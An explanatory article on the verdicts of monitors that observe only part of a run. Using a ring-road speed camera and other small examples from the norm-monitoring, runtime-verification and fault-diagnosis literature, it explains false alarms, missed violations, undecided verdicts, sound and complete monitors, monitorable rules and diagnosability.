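# False positives, false negatives and undecided verdicts of monitors that see only part of a run

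## What does a monitor see, and when is its verdict wrong?

A monitor is a device or program that watches a running system and reports whether the system breaks a rule. Speed cameras monitor traffic, and oversight programs monitor AI agents. Few monitors receive everything that happens. A camera covers one stretch of road, and a log leaves out some events. Behaviour that follows the rule can therefore produce the same readings as behaviour that breaks it, so the monitor may raise a false alarm, miss a violation or be unable to decide.

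Several fields study this problem in different terms. Research on norm monitoring covers how the designer of a multi-agent system, in which many self-directed programs or robots share an environment, can detect agents that break its rules, or "norms". Runtime verification checks a running program against a formal specification, one execution at a time. Fault diagnosis is the study of whether an observer can infer a hidden fault from the signals it can see. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats fault diagnosis and runtime verification as a single question about what an observer can know. In detection theory, each reading is a signal mixed with noise, and the problem is to decide how strong the reading must be to justify an alarm.

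### One camera and three speeds

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) uses a small traffic example. Cars travel round a ring road past positions 1, 2 and 3, and the speed limit between positions 1 and 3 is 60 mph. A car's speed at position 2 is always 60, 70 or 80 mph. A camera monitors the road, but it can detect only whether a car is going over 70 mph.

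A *run* is everything the system does in one execution, whether or not anyone sees it. One lap of the road allows three runs, which differ only in the car's speed at position 2. A *prefix* is the part of a run that has happened so far. All three runs share the same prefix until the car reaches position 2. Alechina and colleagues use finite runs, while *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) uses infinite ones. The definitions below apply to both.

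The *rule* is the property that the monitor checks. Formally, it is the set of runs that comply, and any run outside the set is a violation. On the ring road, the set contains only the 60 mph run. The set doesn't specify when a violation happens, which can depend on how the rule is worded. Alechina and colleagues write the speed limit in two ways, as a prohibition on driving at 70 or 80 at position 2 and as an obligation to have driven at 60 there by the time the car reaches position 3. The same runs violate both versions, but a car at 70 mph breaks the prohibition at position 2 and the obligation only at position 3, the deadline.

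The *observation* is what the monitor receives from a run. Alechina and colleagues describe it using yes-or-no tests that a monitor can make at each moment. The camera in their example has four tests: whether the car is at position 1, at position 2, at position 3, and whether its speed is either 60 or 70 mph. These allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of results, but a car is in one place at a time and has one speed, so only four occur: position 1, position 3, position 2 at 60 or 70 mph, and position 2 at 80 mph. Two runs look alike if they give the same results at every step. The monitor therefore can't tell the 60 and 70 mph runs from each other, but it can distinguish both from the 80 mph run.

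From its observation the monitor arrives at a *candidate set*, all the runs that it treats as possible. Bulling and colleagues write this set as m(r), where r is the run that actually took place. The *verdict* follows from it:

- violation, if every run in m(r) breaks the rule;
- compliance, if every run in m(r) keeps the rule;
- indifference, if m(r) contains runs of both kinds.

An empty candidate set would satisfy the first two conditions at once. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor "broken" if it ever produces an empty set, which the camera never does.

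| Speed at position 2 | Does the run keep the 60 mph limit? | Observation | Candidate set m(r) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Yes | 70 or less | {60, 70} | Indifference |
| 70 mph | No | 70 or less | {60, 70} | Indifference |
| 80 mph | No | Over 70 | {80} | Violation |

A driver at 70 breaks the limit and gets the same verdict as a driver at 60. The camera also never clears anyone, because every reading it can give could also come from a speeding car.

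The verdict remains indifference even if the camera reads "70 or less" on every one of several laps. After two such laps, the candidate set has four members (60 then 60, 60 then 70, 70 then 60, 70 then 70), of which one complies. After ten, it has 1,024 members, and still only one complies. The verdict doesn't change because it depends only on whether a complying candidate exists, not on how likely that candidate is. If the camera reads over 70 on any lap, every candidate includes a lap at 80, so the verdict is violation whatever the other readings were.

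### Correct, sound, complete and imperfect monitors

Bulling and colleagues call a monitor *correct* if its candidate set always contains the actual run, however many other runs it contains. The camera is correct as long as it works properly.

A monitor can be correct and still be useless. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor ideal if m(r) = {r}, meaning that it always singles out the actual run. At the other extreme, m(r) is the set of all runs, whatever happens, as with a camera whose lens cap is on. This monitor is also correct, but on the ring road it would return indifference for every car. An error count can therefore mislead without a count of undecided runs, because this monitor would never issue a wrong verdict.

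A monitor is *sound* if every violation it reports is real, and *complete* if it reports every violation that occurs. The camera is sound because it reports only cars at 80 mph, but incomplete because it misses cars speeding at 70. A device that flagged every passing car would be complete but unsound.

Alechina and colleagues call a monitor *imperfect* if, for at least one run, it cannot decide whether the system kept a given rule. They stress that this depends on the rule and on which runs are possible. If no car on the ring road drove at 70, the reading "70 or less" could only mean 60, and the same camera could decide every case. What a monitor can conclude therefore depends on what its designer knows about the traffic as well as on how precisely the camera measures speed.

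### Two truths and three verdicts

A run is either compliant or in violation, and the monitor can give three verdicts, so there are six possible outcomes. A *positive* is a reported violation, like a positive result on a medical test for a disease.

| | Verdict: violation | Verdict: compliance | Verdict: indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The run complied** | False positive (false alarm) | True negative (correct clearance) | Undecided, complying run |
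| **The run violated** | True positive (detected violation) | False negative (missed violation) | Undecided, violating run |

Only the false positive and the false negative are wrong verdicts. In the two undecided outcomes, the monitor asserts nothing false but fails to determine whether the run complies. The ring-road camera fills three of the six cells: cars at 60 are undecided complying runs, cars at 70 are undecided violating runs, and cars at 80 are true positives. It produces no false positives or false negatives because ambiguity by itself never makes a correct monitor's verdict wrong.

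In practice, somebody has to act on an undecided verdict, and their action can turn it into an error. With the same camera readings, the traffic office produces a false negative for each driver at 70 if it treats every undecided car as compliant, or a false positive for each driver at 60 if it fines every undecided car.

Some monitors have only two outputs, so an undecided run must receive one of them. Bollig defines a diagnoser, the monitor used in fault diagnosis, as a function that returns 1 or 0. It must return 1 once a fixed number of steps has passed after a fault, and it must return 0 as long as no fault has occurred. A 0 can therefore mean either that no fault has occurred or that one has occurred but the evidence has not come in yet. Anyone who reads every 0 as "no fault" will count some undecided runs as compliant.

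### Papers that use the names the other way round

The names of the two errors are not standard. Bulling and colleagues reverse the convention in the table above, defining a "false negative" as a violation reported on a compliant run and a "false positive" as compliance reported on a violating run. Their labels make sense if the monitor is testing for compliance, so that a verdict of compliance counts as the positive result.

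Alechina and colleagues, writing a year later, use the usual convention, in which a false positive is an undeserved report. They say that replacing a rule with a weaker one that the monitor can check fully yields some false negatives but never false positives, so agents will never be "punished unfairly". The two papers use the terms differently even though Dastani is an author of both.

The word "true" also needs care, because Alechina and colleagues' monitor returns true when the run violates the norm, while Bollig's returns true when the property holds.

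| What happened | Bulling and colleagues | Alechina and colleagues | Bollig |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates break the rule | Violation | True | False |
| All candidates keep the rule | Compliance | False | True |
| Candidates of both kinds | Indifference | Undefined | ? |
| Violation reported on a complying run | False negative | False positive | False positive, false alarm |
| Compliance reported on a violating run | False positive | False negative | No separate name |

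Papers in this area use "false positive" in two ways, so a reader should check how a paper defines an error before using its error rates. Under one convention, "no false positives" means that the monitor never reports a violation in a correct run, and under the other it means that the monitor never clears a run that contains a violation.

### Three limits on sight

The camera merges two speeds into one reading, while other monitors miss whole events. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) proposes ways to reconstruct agents' unobserved actions from the ones the monitor did observe. In *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023) give an example in which every event *a* must immediately be followed by *b*, and the actual run begins *a*, *b*, *c*. If the monitor receives *a* and then a marker for an event it cannot read, the missing event may have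 been *b*, which would satisfy the rule, or something else, which would break it. The monitor cannot decide, for the same reason that the camera cannot decide about a car at 70.

With both hidden and blurred events, the monitor has some information about what it is missing. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) explicitly assumes that the monitor has the exact range for every imprecise value and can detect when a gap in the data begins and ends. Under that assumption, a monitor can give sound verdicts despite the gaps. Some gaps don't affect the verdict. For example, if every *c* must eventually be followed by an *a*, then an *a* that arrives after the gap satisfies the rule for every earlier *c*, whatever the gap contained.

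A monitor can learn from a step at which it sees nothing, but only if it knows the step took place. Bollig describes a system that emits a visible signal at every step, except that an invisible error may replace the signal once. An observer that counts steps can infer the error from the missing signal. If the observer records only the visible signals, it sees an unbroken sequence either way and cannot tell a faulty run from a healthy one.

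Distorted events are more dangerous. If *b* disappears without a marker from the earlier run that begins *a*, *b*, *c*, the monitor receives *a* followed by *c* and reports a violation that never happened. The same happens if *b* reaches the monitor as a *c*. Taleb and colleagues point out that the monitor's verdict in these cases is definite but incorrect. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats a damaged stream of events as the original may miss a violation or declare one falsely.

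Distortion makes a monitor incorrect in the sense used above, because the candidate set can exclude the actual run. If the ring-road camera malfunctions and reads a car at 60 as "over 70", the candidate set is {80}, and a law-abiding driver gets a violation verdict. Distortion differs from a hidden event in what information the monitor has about the damage. If a marker replaces the lost *b*, the verdict stays open, but if nothing replaces it, the monitor raises a false alarm.

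The last limit would affect even a monitor with perfect instruments, because part of the run may not have happened yet. Bollig's example is a system that repeats a routine signal for some unknown time, then emits either an error or an all-clear, and afterwards repeats the routine signal for ever. The rule is that no error ever occurs. The monitor receives every event accurately, but it must answer "?" as long as only routine signals have arrived, since both endings remain possible. The first signal of another kind settles the verdict. The ring-road camera has a similar limit while a car is still approaching position 2, because the car's speed there is not yet settled. Once the car has passed position 2 at 70, waiting no longer helps, because nothing later in the lap reveals how fast it was going.

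## Why does an ambiguous observation lead to indifference?

The ring-road camera leaves two of the three speeds undecided but never gives a wrong verdict. Both follow from the fact that its candidate set always contains the actual run. Bulling and colleagues prove that the monitors they construct never report a violation that did not happen, and their argument applies to any monitor with this property. Such a monitor can fail only by returning indifference.

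### From runs to candidate sets

Bulling and colleagues start from a transition system, a set of states with arrows that show which states can follow which. One state is the initial state, and every state has at least one outgoing arrow. A run is an infinite path from the initial state. A monitor is a function m that assigns to every run r its candidate set m(r).

The function describes the roadside device from outside. Its input is the actual run r, which the device cannot access, and its output m(r) is the set of runs that the device would treat as possible if r took place. The function does not refer to the rule. According to Bulling and colleagues, earlier work tied each monitor to the norms it had to check and assumed that the monitor could observe everything those norms required. Defining the monitor separately from the rule lets a designer ask which rules a given monitor can check.

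A diagram can show the same information, with one dot for each run and an arrow from r to r′ whenever r′ belongs to m(r). Bulling and colleagues show that the properties of a monitor match familiar properties of relations.

| The monitor is | Condition on the candidate sets | Property of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every run r belongs to m(r) | Reflexive: every run has an arrow to itself |
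| Consistent | If r₁ and r₂ both belong to m(r₃), then r₁ belongs to m(r₂) and r₂ to m(r₁) | Euclidean |
| Broken | m(r) is empty for at least one r | Not serial: some run has no outgoing arrow |
| Ideal | m(r) = {r} for every r | Identity: each run has an arrow to itself and no other |

Consistency requires that if two runs appear together in a candidate set, each also appears in the other's candidate set.

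A monitor that is both correct and consistent sorts the runs into separate groups, or cells. Suppose that r₂ belongs to m(r₁). By correctness r₁ belongs to m(r₁) too, so by consistency r₁ belongs to m(r₂). Now suppose that r₃ also belongs to m(r₂). Then r₁ and r₃ are both in m(r₂), so by consistency r₃ belongs to m(r₁). Each run's candidate set is therefore its whole cell, and runs in the same cell always receive the same verdict. The ring-road camera has two cells, {60, 70} and {80}.

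Not every correct monitor is consistent. For example, a device that gives a car's speed only to within 10 mph might have m(60) = {60, 70}, m(70) = {60, 70, 80} and m(80) = {70, 80}. It is correct but not consistent, because m(70) contains both 60 and 80 while m(60) omits 80. Its candidate sets are also wider than they need to be. Only a car at 60 produces {60, 70}, so anyone who knew how the device worked could infer the exact speed from that set.

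### Why a correct monitor is never wrong

Suppose that run r takes place and a correct monitor reports a violation.

1. By the definition of the verdict, every run in m(r) breaks the rule.
2. Because the monitor is correct, r is one of the runs in m(r).
3. Therefore r breaks the rule, and the report is true.

The same result holds for a verdict of compliance, with "breaks" replaced by "keeps". The actual run is one of the candidates, so whatever is true of every candidate is true of the actual run, and a correct monitor gives neither false positives nor false negatives. Bulling and colleagues state the result for violation verdicts, call it soundness, and prove it by contradiction. If the monitor reported a violation on a complying run, every candidate would have to break the rule, including that run.

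The argument depends only on correctness, so it holds regardless of how large the candidate set is, how the monitor obtained its observation or whether the monitor is consistent. The device that reads to within 10 mph is therefore also sound. It reports a violation for a car at 80, when both candidates are speeding, and returns indifference for the other two speeds.

Completeness requires the converse, that whenever r breaks the rule, every candidate run in m(r) breaks it too. Correctness doesn't guarantee this, because other runs in m(r) may comply even when r does not, and one complying run is enough to prevent a verdict of violation. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor *sufficient* for a rule if it is both sound and complete. A correct monitor is always sound, so only its completeness needs to be checked.

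A monitor can therefore give a wrong definite verdict only when the actual run is missing from its candidate set. The run can be missing because an event leaves no trace, for example, or because the designer's model omits something the system can do. Even then, the verdict can be right by luck, as it is when a camera stuck on "over 70" gives its verdict on a car at 70.

| Device | m(60) | m(70) | m(80) | Correct? | Consistent? | Wrong verdicts |
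|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working camera | {60, 70} | {60, 70} | {80} | Yes | Yes | None |
| Reads to within 10 mph | {60, 70} | {60, 70, 80} | {70, 80} | Yes | No | None |
| Stuck on "over 70" | {80} | {80} | {80} | No | Yes | False alarm at 60 |
| Stuck on "60" | {60} | {60} | {60} | No | Yes | Missed violations at 70 and 80 |

Both stuck cameras are consistent, and neither ever returns indifference. Someone who saw only the verdicts would think the stuck cameras were more decisive than the working one.

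### When no candidate is left

Suppose the traffic office installs a second sensor beside the camera and keeps only the runs that fit both readings. If the camera reads "over 70" while a faulty sensor reads "70 or less", no run fits, and the combined monitor is broken. An empty set has no member that could be a counterexample, so it is true both that every member breaks the rule and that every member keeps it. The definitions therefore make the monitor return both violation and compliance, one of which must be wrong. This can't happen with a correct monitor, because m(r) always contains r.

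Software monitors need a way to handle ambiguous observations. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) gives the monitor a model of the system to use as an assumption about what it cannot observe. As the monitor reads the observations, it keeps one collection of the ways the system could satisfy the property and another of the ways it could violate it. The verdict depends only on which of these collections are empty.

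| Can the system still satisfy the property? | Can it still violate the property? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | True under the assumption |
| No | Yes | False under the assumption |
| No | No | Out of model |

The last row replaces the contradictory double verdict with a message that the observation doesn't fit the model. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) includes the same fourth verdict for rules about exact timing. There, an earlier verdict of satisfaction or violation can change to the fourth one if an observation contradicts the assumption that the earlier verdict depended on.

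This safeguard detects a mistake only if no candidates remain. The camera stuck on "over 70" always leaves one candidate, a car at 80, so its output looks normal.

### A monitor that sees only the first step

Bulling and colleagues illustrate the difference between soundness and completeness with a system of three states, q0, q1 and q2. The system starts in q0 and moves to q1 or q2, and from either it can return to q0. A statement p is true in q0 and q1 but false in q2. The rule is that p must always be true, so a run satisfies the rule only if it never visits q2. The only such run alternates between q0 and q1 forever.

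The monitor sees only where the system goes on its first step. Its candidate set m(r) therefore contains all the runs that share r's first step, which divides the runs into two cells.

If the first step leads to q2, the rule is already broken in every candidate, and the monitor reports a violation. If it leads to q1, the cell contains the alternating run together with all the runs that visit q2 at some later point. Take the run q0, q1, q0, q2, q0, q2 and so on, with the last two states repeating for ever. It breaks the rule at its fourth state, long after the monitor has stopped looking. The verdict comes out as follows:

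- "Every candidate breaks the rule" is false, because the alternating run is a candidate and keeps it.
- "Every candidate keeps the rule" is false, because the actual run is a candidate and breaks it.
- The monitor therefore returns indifference.

The monitor is incomplete, because a complete monitor would have reported this violation. It is still sound, because it reports a violation only after a first step to q2. The alternating run gets the same verdict of indifference, so this monitor never confirms compliance either.

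In another example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. When both are waiting, the car from the right has priority, and the two must never be on the narrow stretch together. One simple monitor checks only that the car from the right is through whenever the car from the left is. If this check ever fails, the car from the left got through first. It must have either ignored the other car's priority or shared the narrow stretch with it, so every run that fits this observation is a violation.

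An answer of "yes" throughout is ambiguous because it fits both a lawful crossing in which the right-hand car goes first and a run in which both cars enter together and leave together. A "yes" therefore proves nothing, although a "no" proves a violation. Bulling and colleagues then combine several such monitors by keeping only the runs that all of them allow.

### What the monitor knows

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, defines knowing by the same test. An observer knows a statement if it is true in every situation that fits the observer's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but can't see it. The hen in the yard always clucks, and a dog there would never bark. Zoe knows that there is a hen, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog, because her information fits either case.

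A verdict of violation means the monitor knows the system broke the rule, and a verdict of compliance means it knows the system kept the rule. Indifference means the monitor doesn't know whether the system kept it. Bollig defines monitors this way and has a separate operator for "knows whether", which holds if the observer knows that a statement is true or knows that it is false. "Knows" is used here in a technical sense that implies nothing about a mind. The monitor knows a statement if it is true of every run that fits the observation.

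In this vocabulary, the soundness result is the principle philosophers call veridicality, that nobody can know something false. According to the encyclopedia, it holds exactly when the relation between situations is reflexive, which is the condition for a correct monitor. The reverse principle, that whatever is true is known, fails in general. In the ring road example, a car at 70 is speeding, but this isn't known from the camera's observation.

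An incorrect monitor's verdicts are beliefs rather than knowledge, because they can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several leading authors treat this as the defining difference between belief and knowledge. Logicians usually require only that beliefs not contradict each other, which means that at least one situation must remain possible. A broken monitor fails even this weaker requirement because it rules out every situation.

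Consistency corresponds to negative introspection, the principle that an observer who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. Correctness and consistency together also ensure that an observer who knows something knows that they know it. This fails for an observer using the device that reads to within 10 mph. When a car passes at 80, both candidates are speeding, so the observer knows that there is a violation. But one candidate is a car at 70, and if the car had been going 70, the observer would have been undecided. The observer therefore doesn't know that they know of the violation. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has used slightly inexact observation of this kind to argue that people can know things without knowing that they know them.

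The definition of a verdict assumes that the monitor reaches every conclusion its candidate set supports. Epistemic logic similarly assumes that people know every logical consequence of what they know, which is the main complaint against it as an account of human reasoning. A real monitor may run out of time before it has examined all the candidates. If it then returns indifference, it may leave undecided a violation that its information was enough to settle. This makes the monitor incomplete, but it stays sound as long as it issues a definite verdict only after finishing the check.

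Indifference can be desirable. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) contrasts fault diagnosis, in which the observer should eventually know that a fault occurred, with *opacity*, a confidentiality requirement that the observer never know that a secret event occurred. Bollig gives the example of a computer system whose users want outsiders to see ordinary logins but never be sure that someone has opened a confidential file. His stricter version of opacity also prevents the observer from knowing that the secret event did not occur. A system meets this stricter requirement if a monitor watching for the secret event would return indifference at every moment of every run.

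### Perfect for one rule, imperfect for another

The monitors of Alechina and colleagues sort runs into cells by their test results, so they are correct and consistent by construction. For a given rule, each cell contains only violating runs, only complying runs or a mixture. A monitor is *perfect* for the rule if no cell is mixed and *imperfect* otherwise. The ring-road camera is imperfect for the 60 mph limit because its cell {60, 70} is mixed.

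For monitors with cells, "perfect" and "sufficient" are equivalent. This holds even though a perfect monitor must also decide about every run that keeps the rule, while soundness and completeness concern only reports of violations. If a cell is mixed, the violating runs in it go unreported, so the monitor is incomplete. If no cell is mixed, every violating run lies in a cell that contains only violations, and the monitor reports it.

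Without consistency, the two notions are not equivalent. Suppose a road has only two speeds, 60 and 70, and a device has m(60) = {60, 70} and m(70) = {70}. The device reports every speeding car and no others, so it is sufficient, but it never clears a car at 60.

In the three-state system, whether the monitor is perfect depends on the rule and the set of possible runs. The monitor that sees only the first step is imperfect for "p is always true", but it is perfect for "p is true after the first step" because it sees exactly what that rule concerns. It also becomes perfect for the original rule, without seeing any more of the run, if the system can no longer reach q2 after starting with q1. The cell that was undecided then contains only the alternating run, so the monitor can report compliance.

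Alechina and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a perfect monitor, whatever the system can do. Each of their norms has a condition that activates it, a state that it requires or forbids, and a deadline. If the monitor can express all three by combining its tests, it is perfect for that norm. The proof is that two runs with the same test results at every step must also match at every step in whether the norm is active, whether the required or forbidden state has occurred, and whether the deadline has arrived, so either both runs break the norm or neither does.

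For the obligation to have driven at 60 by position 3, the camera can test for the activating condition (position 1) and the deadline (position 3), but it can't distinguish a speed of 60 from 70, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Suppose the designer assumes that nobody drives at 70, so that "70 or less" leaves only {60}. If a driver then passes at 70, the actual run is missing from the candidate set, and the camera clears a speeding car when it would otherwise have returned indifference.

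## Does watching longer settle an undecided verdict?

A monitor can be undecided because the event that determines whether the run follows the rule has not happened yet, or because the monitor missed it. On the ring road, a car still approaching position 2 could keep or break the speed limit there. If the car has already passed position 2 at 70 and the monitor missed it, the limit has already been broken.

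Which explanation applies depends on the verdict the monitor would return if it had received the whole prefix, with nothing hidden or blurred. If it would still return indifference, the future is open. If it would return a definite verdict, a hidden event is responsible. When only the future is open, all the candidates share one prefix and differ in what comes next, whereas when an event was hidden, they already have different pasts. In *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues write an unclear event as the set of events it might have been, and treat the future separately as the set of possible continuations.

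Watching longer can settle an undecided verdict, but it may take a long time, and for some rules and systems it never happens. Watching longer can't make a correct monitor less certain, provided that the monitor remembers what it has seen. Each new observation can rule out candidate runs but cannot bring one back, so once all the candidates agree, they continue to agree. Bollig uses this reasoning to prove that his monitors' definite verdicts are permanent.

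### Rules about a run that has not ended

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a standard language for rules about the order of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- "next p" means that p holds at the following step;
- "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step;
- "always p" means that p holds now and at every later step;
- "p until q" means that q holds now or at some later step, and that p holds at every step before then.

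The operators can be nested. "Always eventually p" means that at every step of the run, p happens then or at a later step, so p happens infinitely often.

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a monitor has only a finite prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) therefore use three truth values in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. A prefix makes a formula true if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, false if every continuation violates it, and inconclusive otherwise. For a monitor that sees everything, the candidate set is the set of all continuations of the prefix, so the three values are the verdicts of compliance, violation and indifference.

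Kallwies and colleagues use the rule "p until q" as an example. If q holds at the first step, the verdict is compliance, whatever follows. If neither p nor q holds, the verdict is violation, because p failed before q held. If only p holds, the verdict is indifference and the monitor applies the same test at the next step. A run in which p holds forever and q never does breaks the rule, but the monitor never reports a violation, because q could still hold at a later step.

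The monitor can check the infinitely many possible continuations without listing them. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes the standard construction, which turns the formula and its negation into two automata, machines that move between states as they read a run one event at a time. The construction then discards every state from which no accepted continuation remains. If the automaton for the negation has no state left, no continuation can break the rule, and the verdict is compliance. If the automaton for the formula has none left, the verdict is violation. The size of the combined machine can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though the formulas people write are usually short.

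Kallwies and colleagues call such a monitor impartial because it withholds a definite verdict while different continuations of the run could still lead to different verdicts, and anticipatory because it gives a verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. This can happen before the event itself, for example when a robot can no longer avoid a crash. Their own monitors also give a lower and an upper bound on the number of steps until a chosen condition holds. If the condition is a crash, bounds of 1 and 1 mean that the robot will crash at the next step, while bounds of 2 and infinity mean that it can't crash until the step after that, if at all. An operator can use either result to decide whether to brake.

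What a monitor can ever report depends on the form of the rule. The table assumes that the monitor sees every event and that any event can follow any other.

| Rule | Can the monitor report a violation? | Can it report compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Always p | Yes, at the first step without p | No |
| Eventually p | No | Yes, when p happens |
| Next p | Yes, at the second step | Yes, at the second step |
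| p until q | Yes, if p fails before q happens | Yes, when q happens |
| Eventually p, or always q | No | Yes, when p happens |
| Always eventually p | No | No |
| From some step on, always p | No | No |

Most safety requirements have the form "always p", for example that a robot always keeps its distance from people. A run that complies with such a rule stays undecided however long the monitor watches, even if the monitor sees everything. Anyone counting undecided runs therefore needs to separate those with no violation so far from those in which the monitor may have missed one.

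### Rules that no finite prefix can settle

Bollig calls a rule *monitorable* if, after every possible observation, at least one finite continuation would lead to a definite verdict. A run may still never get a verdict, even if the rule is monitorable. For example, "eventually p" is monitorable because p could always happen at the next step, but if p never happens, the verdict stays undecided forever.

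The rule "always eventually p" is not monitorable. After any finite prefix, no matter how often p has occurred, the run satisfies the rule if p happens at every later step and breaks it if p never happens again. The monitor's verdict is therefore undecided at every step of every run. Better instruments would not help, because this monitor already sees everything. Bollig calls a prefix "ugly" if no extension of it leads to a definite verdict, and every prefix is ugly for this rule.

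Ferrando and Cardoso face the same difficulty with a simulated rover that patrols a nuclear facility. One of their rules is that the rover must always eventually inspect tank 1. Watching longer cannot settle whether the rover obeys this rule, because it may stop inspecting the tank after a thousand inspections or resume after a month without one.

They propose a *partial monitor*, which has a fourth verdict, "give up", for prefixes that are ugly. To build one, they take the ordinary monitor and relabel as "give up" every undecided state from which no path leads to a state with a definite verdict. Finding these states takes polynomial time in the size of the monitor. For the tank rule, the starting state is one of them, so the partial monitor outputs "give up" before the rover has moved.

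Partial monitors are more useful when only one branch of a rule is undecidable. In another of Ferrando and Cardoso's rules, the rover may register low radiation until it registers either high or medium radiation. It must then eventually move to a decontamination zone if the reading was high, or keep inspecting the tanks forever if it was medium.

| Readings so far | Verdict of the partial monitor |
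|---|---|
| Low only | Indifference |
| Low, then high | Indifference |
| Low, then high, and later a move to decontamination | Compliance |
| Low, then medium | Give up |
| Low, then some event the rule does not allow there | Violation |

Accepting only monitorable rules would exclude this one because of its medium branch, and the definite verdicts on the other branches would be lost. A "give up" verdict, like indifference, leaves the run undecided and doesn't imply that the rover has done anything wrong. But it also means that more watching is pointless, so the operator can use the memory and computing power elsewhere.

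Ferrando and Cardoso accept that it is better to replace the plain tank rule with a different one. If the new rule required an inspection at least every hundred steps, for example, a monitor would report a violation as soon as a hundred steps passed without one. This rule is stricter, though, because a rover that inspects the tank every 150 steps would break it but still satisfy the original.

Knowledge of the system can also make a rule monitorable. Suppose the rover sends a signal when its battery fails, after which it can never move again. On receiving the signal, the monitor can report that the tank rule is violated, because the rover cannot resume its patrol. Without this knowledge, the monitor has to allow for every continuation that can be written down, including physically impossible ones.

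Watching a single run also can't show that a system is *unable* to do something. In *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring*, Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues study a logic that can express rules about what a system is able to do, for example that a server can accept a request. If the server accepts one, the monitor can report that the rule holds. If it doesn't, the monitor can't report a violation, because the server might have accepted a request had the run gone differently. Francalanza and colleagues treat soundness as the least that a monitor should offer, but they find strong completeness, which requires a monitor to report every satisfaction and every violation, too strict for much of their logic.

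### Faults that come to light later

When the deciding event has already happened unseen, waiting helps only if the event has visible consequences and the monitor has a model that connects the two. In a small example from Kallwies and colleagues, the model is that q always holds at the step after p. At the first step, the monitor observes that q holds but not whether p does. At the second step, it observes that p holds and q does not. If p had held at the first step, q would hold at the second, so the monitor can now rule out p at the first step.

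Researchers in fault diagnosis study when this kind of inference is certain to work. A system is *diagnosable* if an observer who can't see a fault directly will always know that it has occurred within some fixed number of steps afterward. The observer only has to determine whether a fault has already occurred, so uncertainty about how the run will continue doesn't prevent an answer.

Bollig compares several systems that emit a routine signal at every step as long as they are healthy. At any step a fault may occur, and at that step the observer still receives the routine signal. The systems differ in what comes next:

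- in S₁, one more routine signal follows, and then a warning signal for ever;
- in S₂, routine signals follow for ever;
- in S₄, any finite number of routine signals may follow, and then the warning signal for ever.

In S₁ the warning comes two steps after the fault. In S₂ it never comes, and a faulty run gives exactly the same readings as a healthy one, so the observer learns nothing by waiting. In S₄ every fault is eventually revealed, but for any limit, say a thousand steps, some faulty run shows only routine signals for longer than that. Bollig therefore counts S₁ as diagnosable but not S₂ or S₄, though S₄ satisfies a weaker, "unbounded" version of the definition.

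A diagnoser keeps only the set of states the system could now be in, which Bollig calls the belief set, so it doesn't need to store all the candidate runs, whose number may grow without limit. When a signal arrives, the diagnoser follows every transition from those states that would have produced the signal, and the states it reaches become the new set. It reports a fault when every state in the new set lies after a fault.

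For S₁, four states are enough: healthy, just faulted, one step past the fault, and warning. Suppose that the fault occurs at step 5.

| Step | Signal | Possible states now | When a fault may have occurred | Fault reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Routine | Healthy, just faulted, one step past | Never, step 3 or step 4 | No |
| 5 | Routine | Healthy, just faulted, one step past | Never, step 4 or step 5 | No |
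| 6 | Routine | Healthy, just faulted, one step past | Never, step 5 or step 6 | No |
| 7 | Warning | Warning | Step 5 | Yes |

The belief set stays the same from step 4 to step 6, although the candidate runs behind it change. At step 7, only the state "one step past the fault" has a transition that emits a warning, so the other two states leave the belief set.

A routine signal at step 7 would also have shown the diagnoser that the system was still healthy at step 5, since a fault at step 5 would have produced a warning by then. More generally, Bollig proves that a single observer detects every fault within D steps exactly when, in a healthy run, the observer can always rule out faults that occurred D or more steps ago. The equivalence fails for several observers who watch different signals and don't pool them.

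The same procedure for S₄ needs only three states: healthy, faulty and warning. After any number of routine signals the belief set is still {healthy, faulty}, so these signals never rule out a past fault. The first warning reduces the set to {warning}. The diagnoser can then report that a fault has occurred but not when, since it could have been at any earlier step. In S₂ the belief set stays {healthy, faulty} for ever.

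S₄ depends on an unusual feature of its model, a guarantee that the routine signals after a fault will eventually stop, with no limit on how long that takes. Without this guarantee, the signals could continue for ever, the run would look healthy, and the fault might never be detected, as in S₂. Bollig notes that in finite-state models without such guarantees, if every fault is eventually detected, there is a fixed limit on how long detection takes. This is because a faulty run and a healthy run that look alike for long enough must return to a pair of states they have been in before. They could then repeat that stretch for ever and never become distinguishable.

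A designer can check whether a system is diagnosable before it runs. The system is not diagnosable within D steps if it allows two runs with the same readings, one with a fault at some step k and the other with no fault up to step k + D. Bollig states that a computer can search for such a pair in polynomial time. If it finds none, the belief-set procedure detects every fault within D steps and raises no false alarms.

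Opacity requires that an observer never learn that a secret event occurred. It is the dual of diagnosability. If the hidden event in S₂ is a secret, the same property that makes the system useless for diagnosis makes it opaque. However, a system that reveals some occurrences and conceals others meets neither requirement, so the two are not simply opposites.

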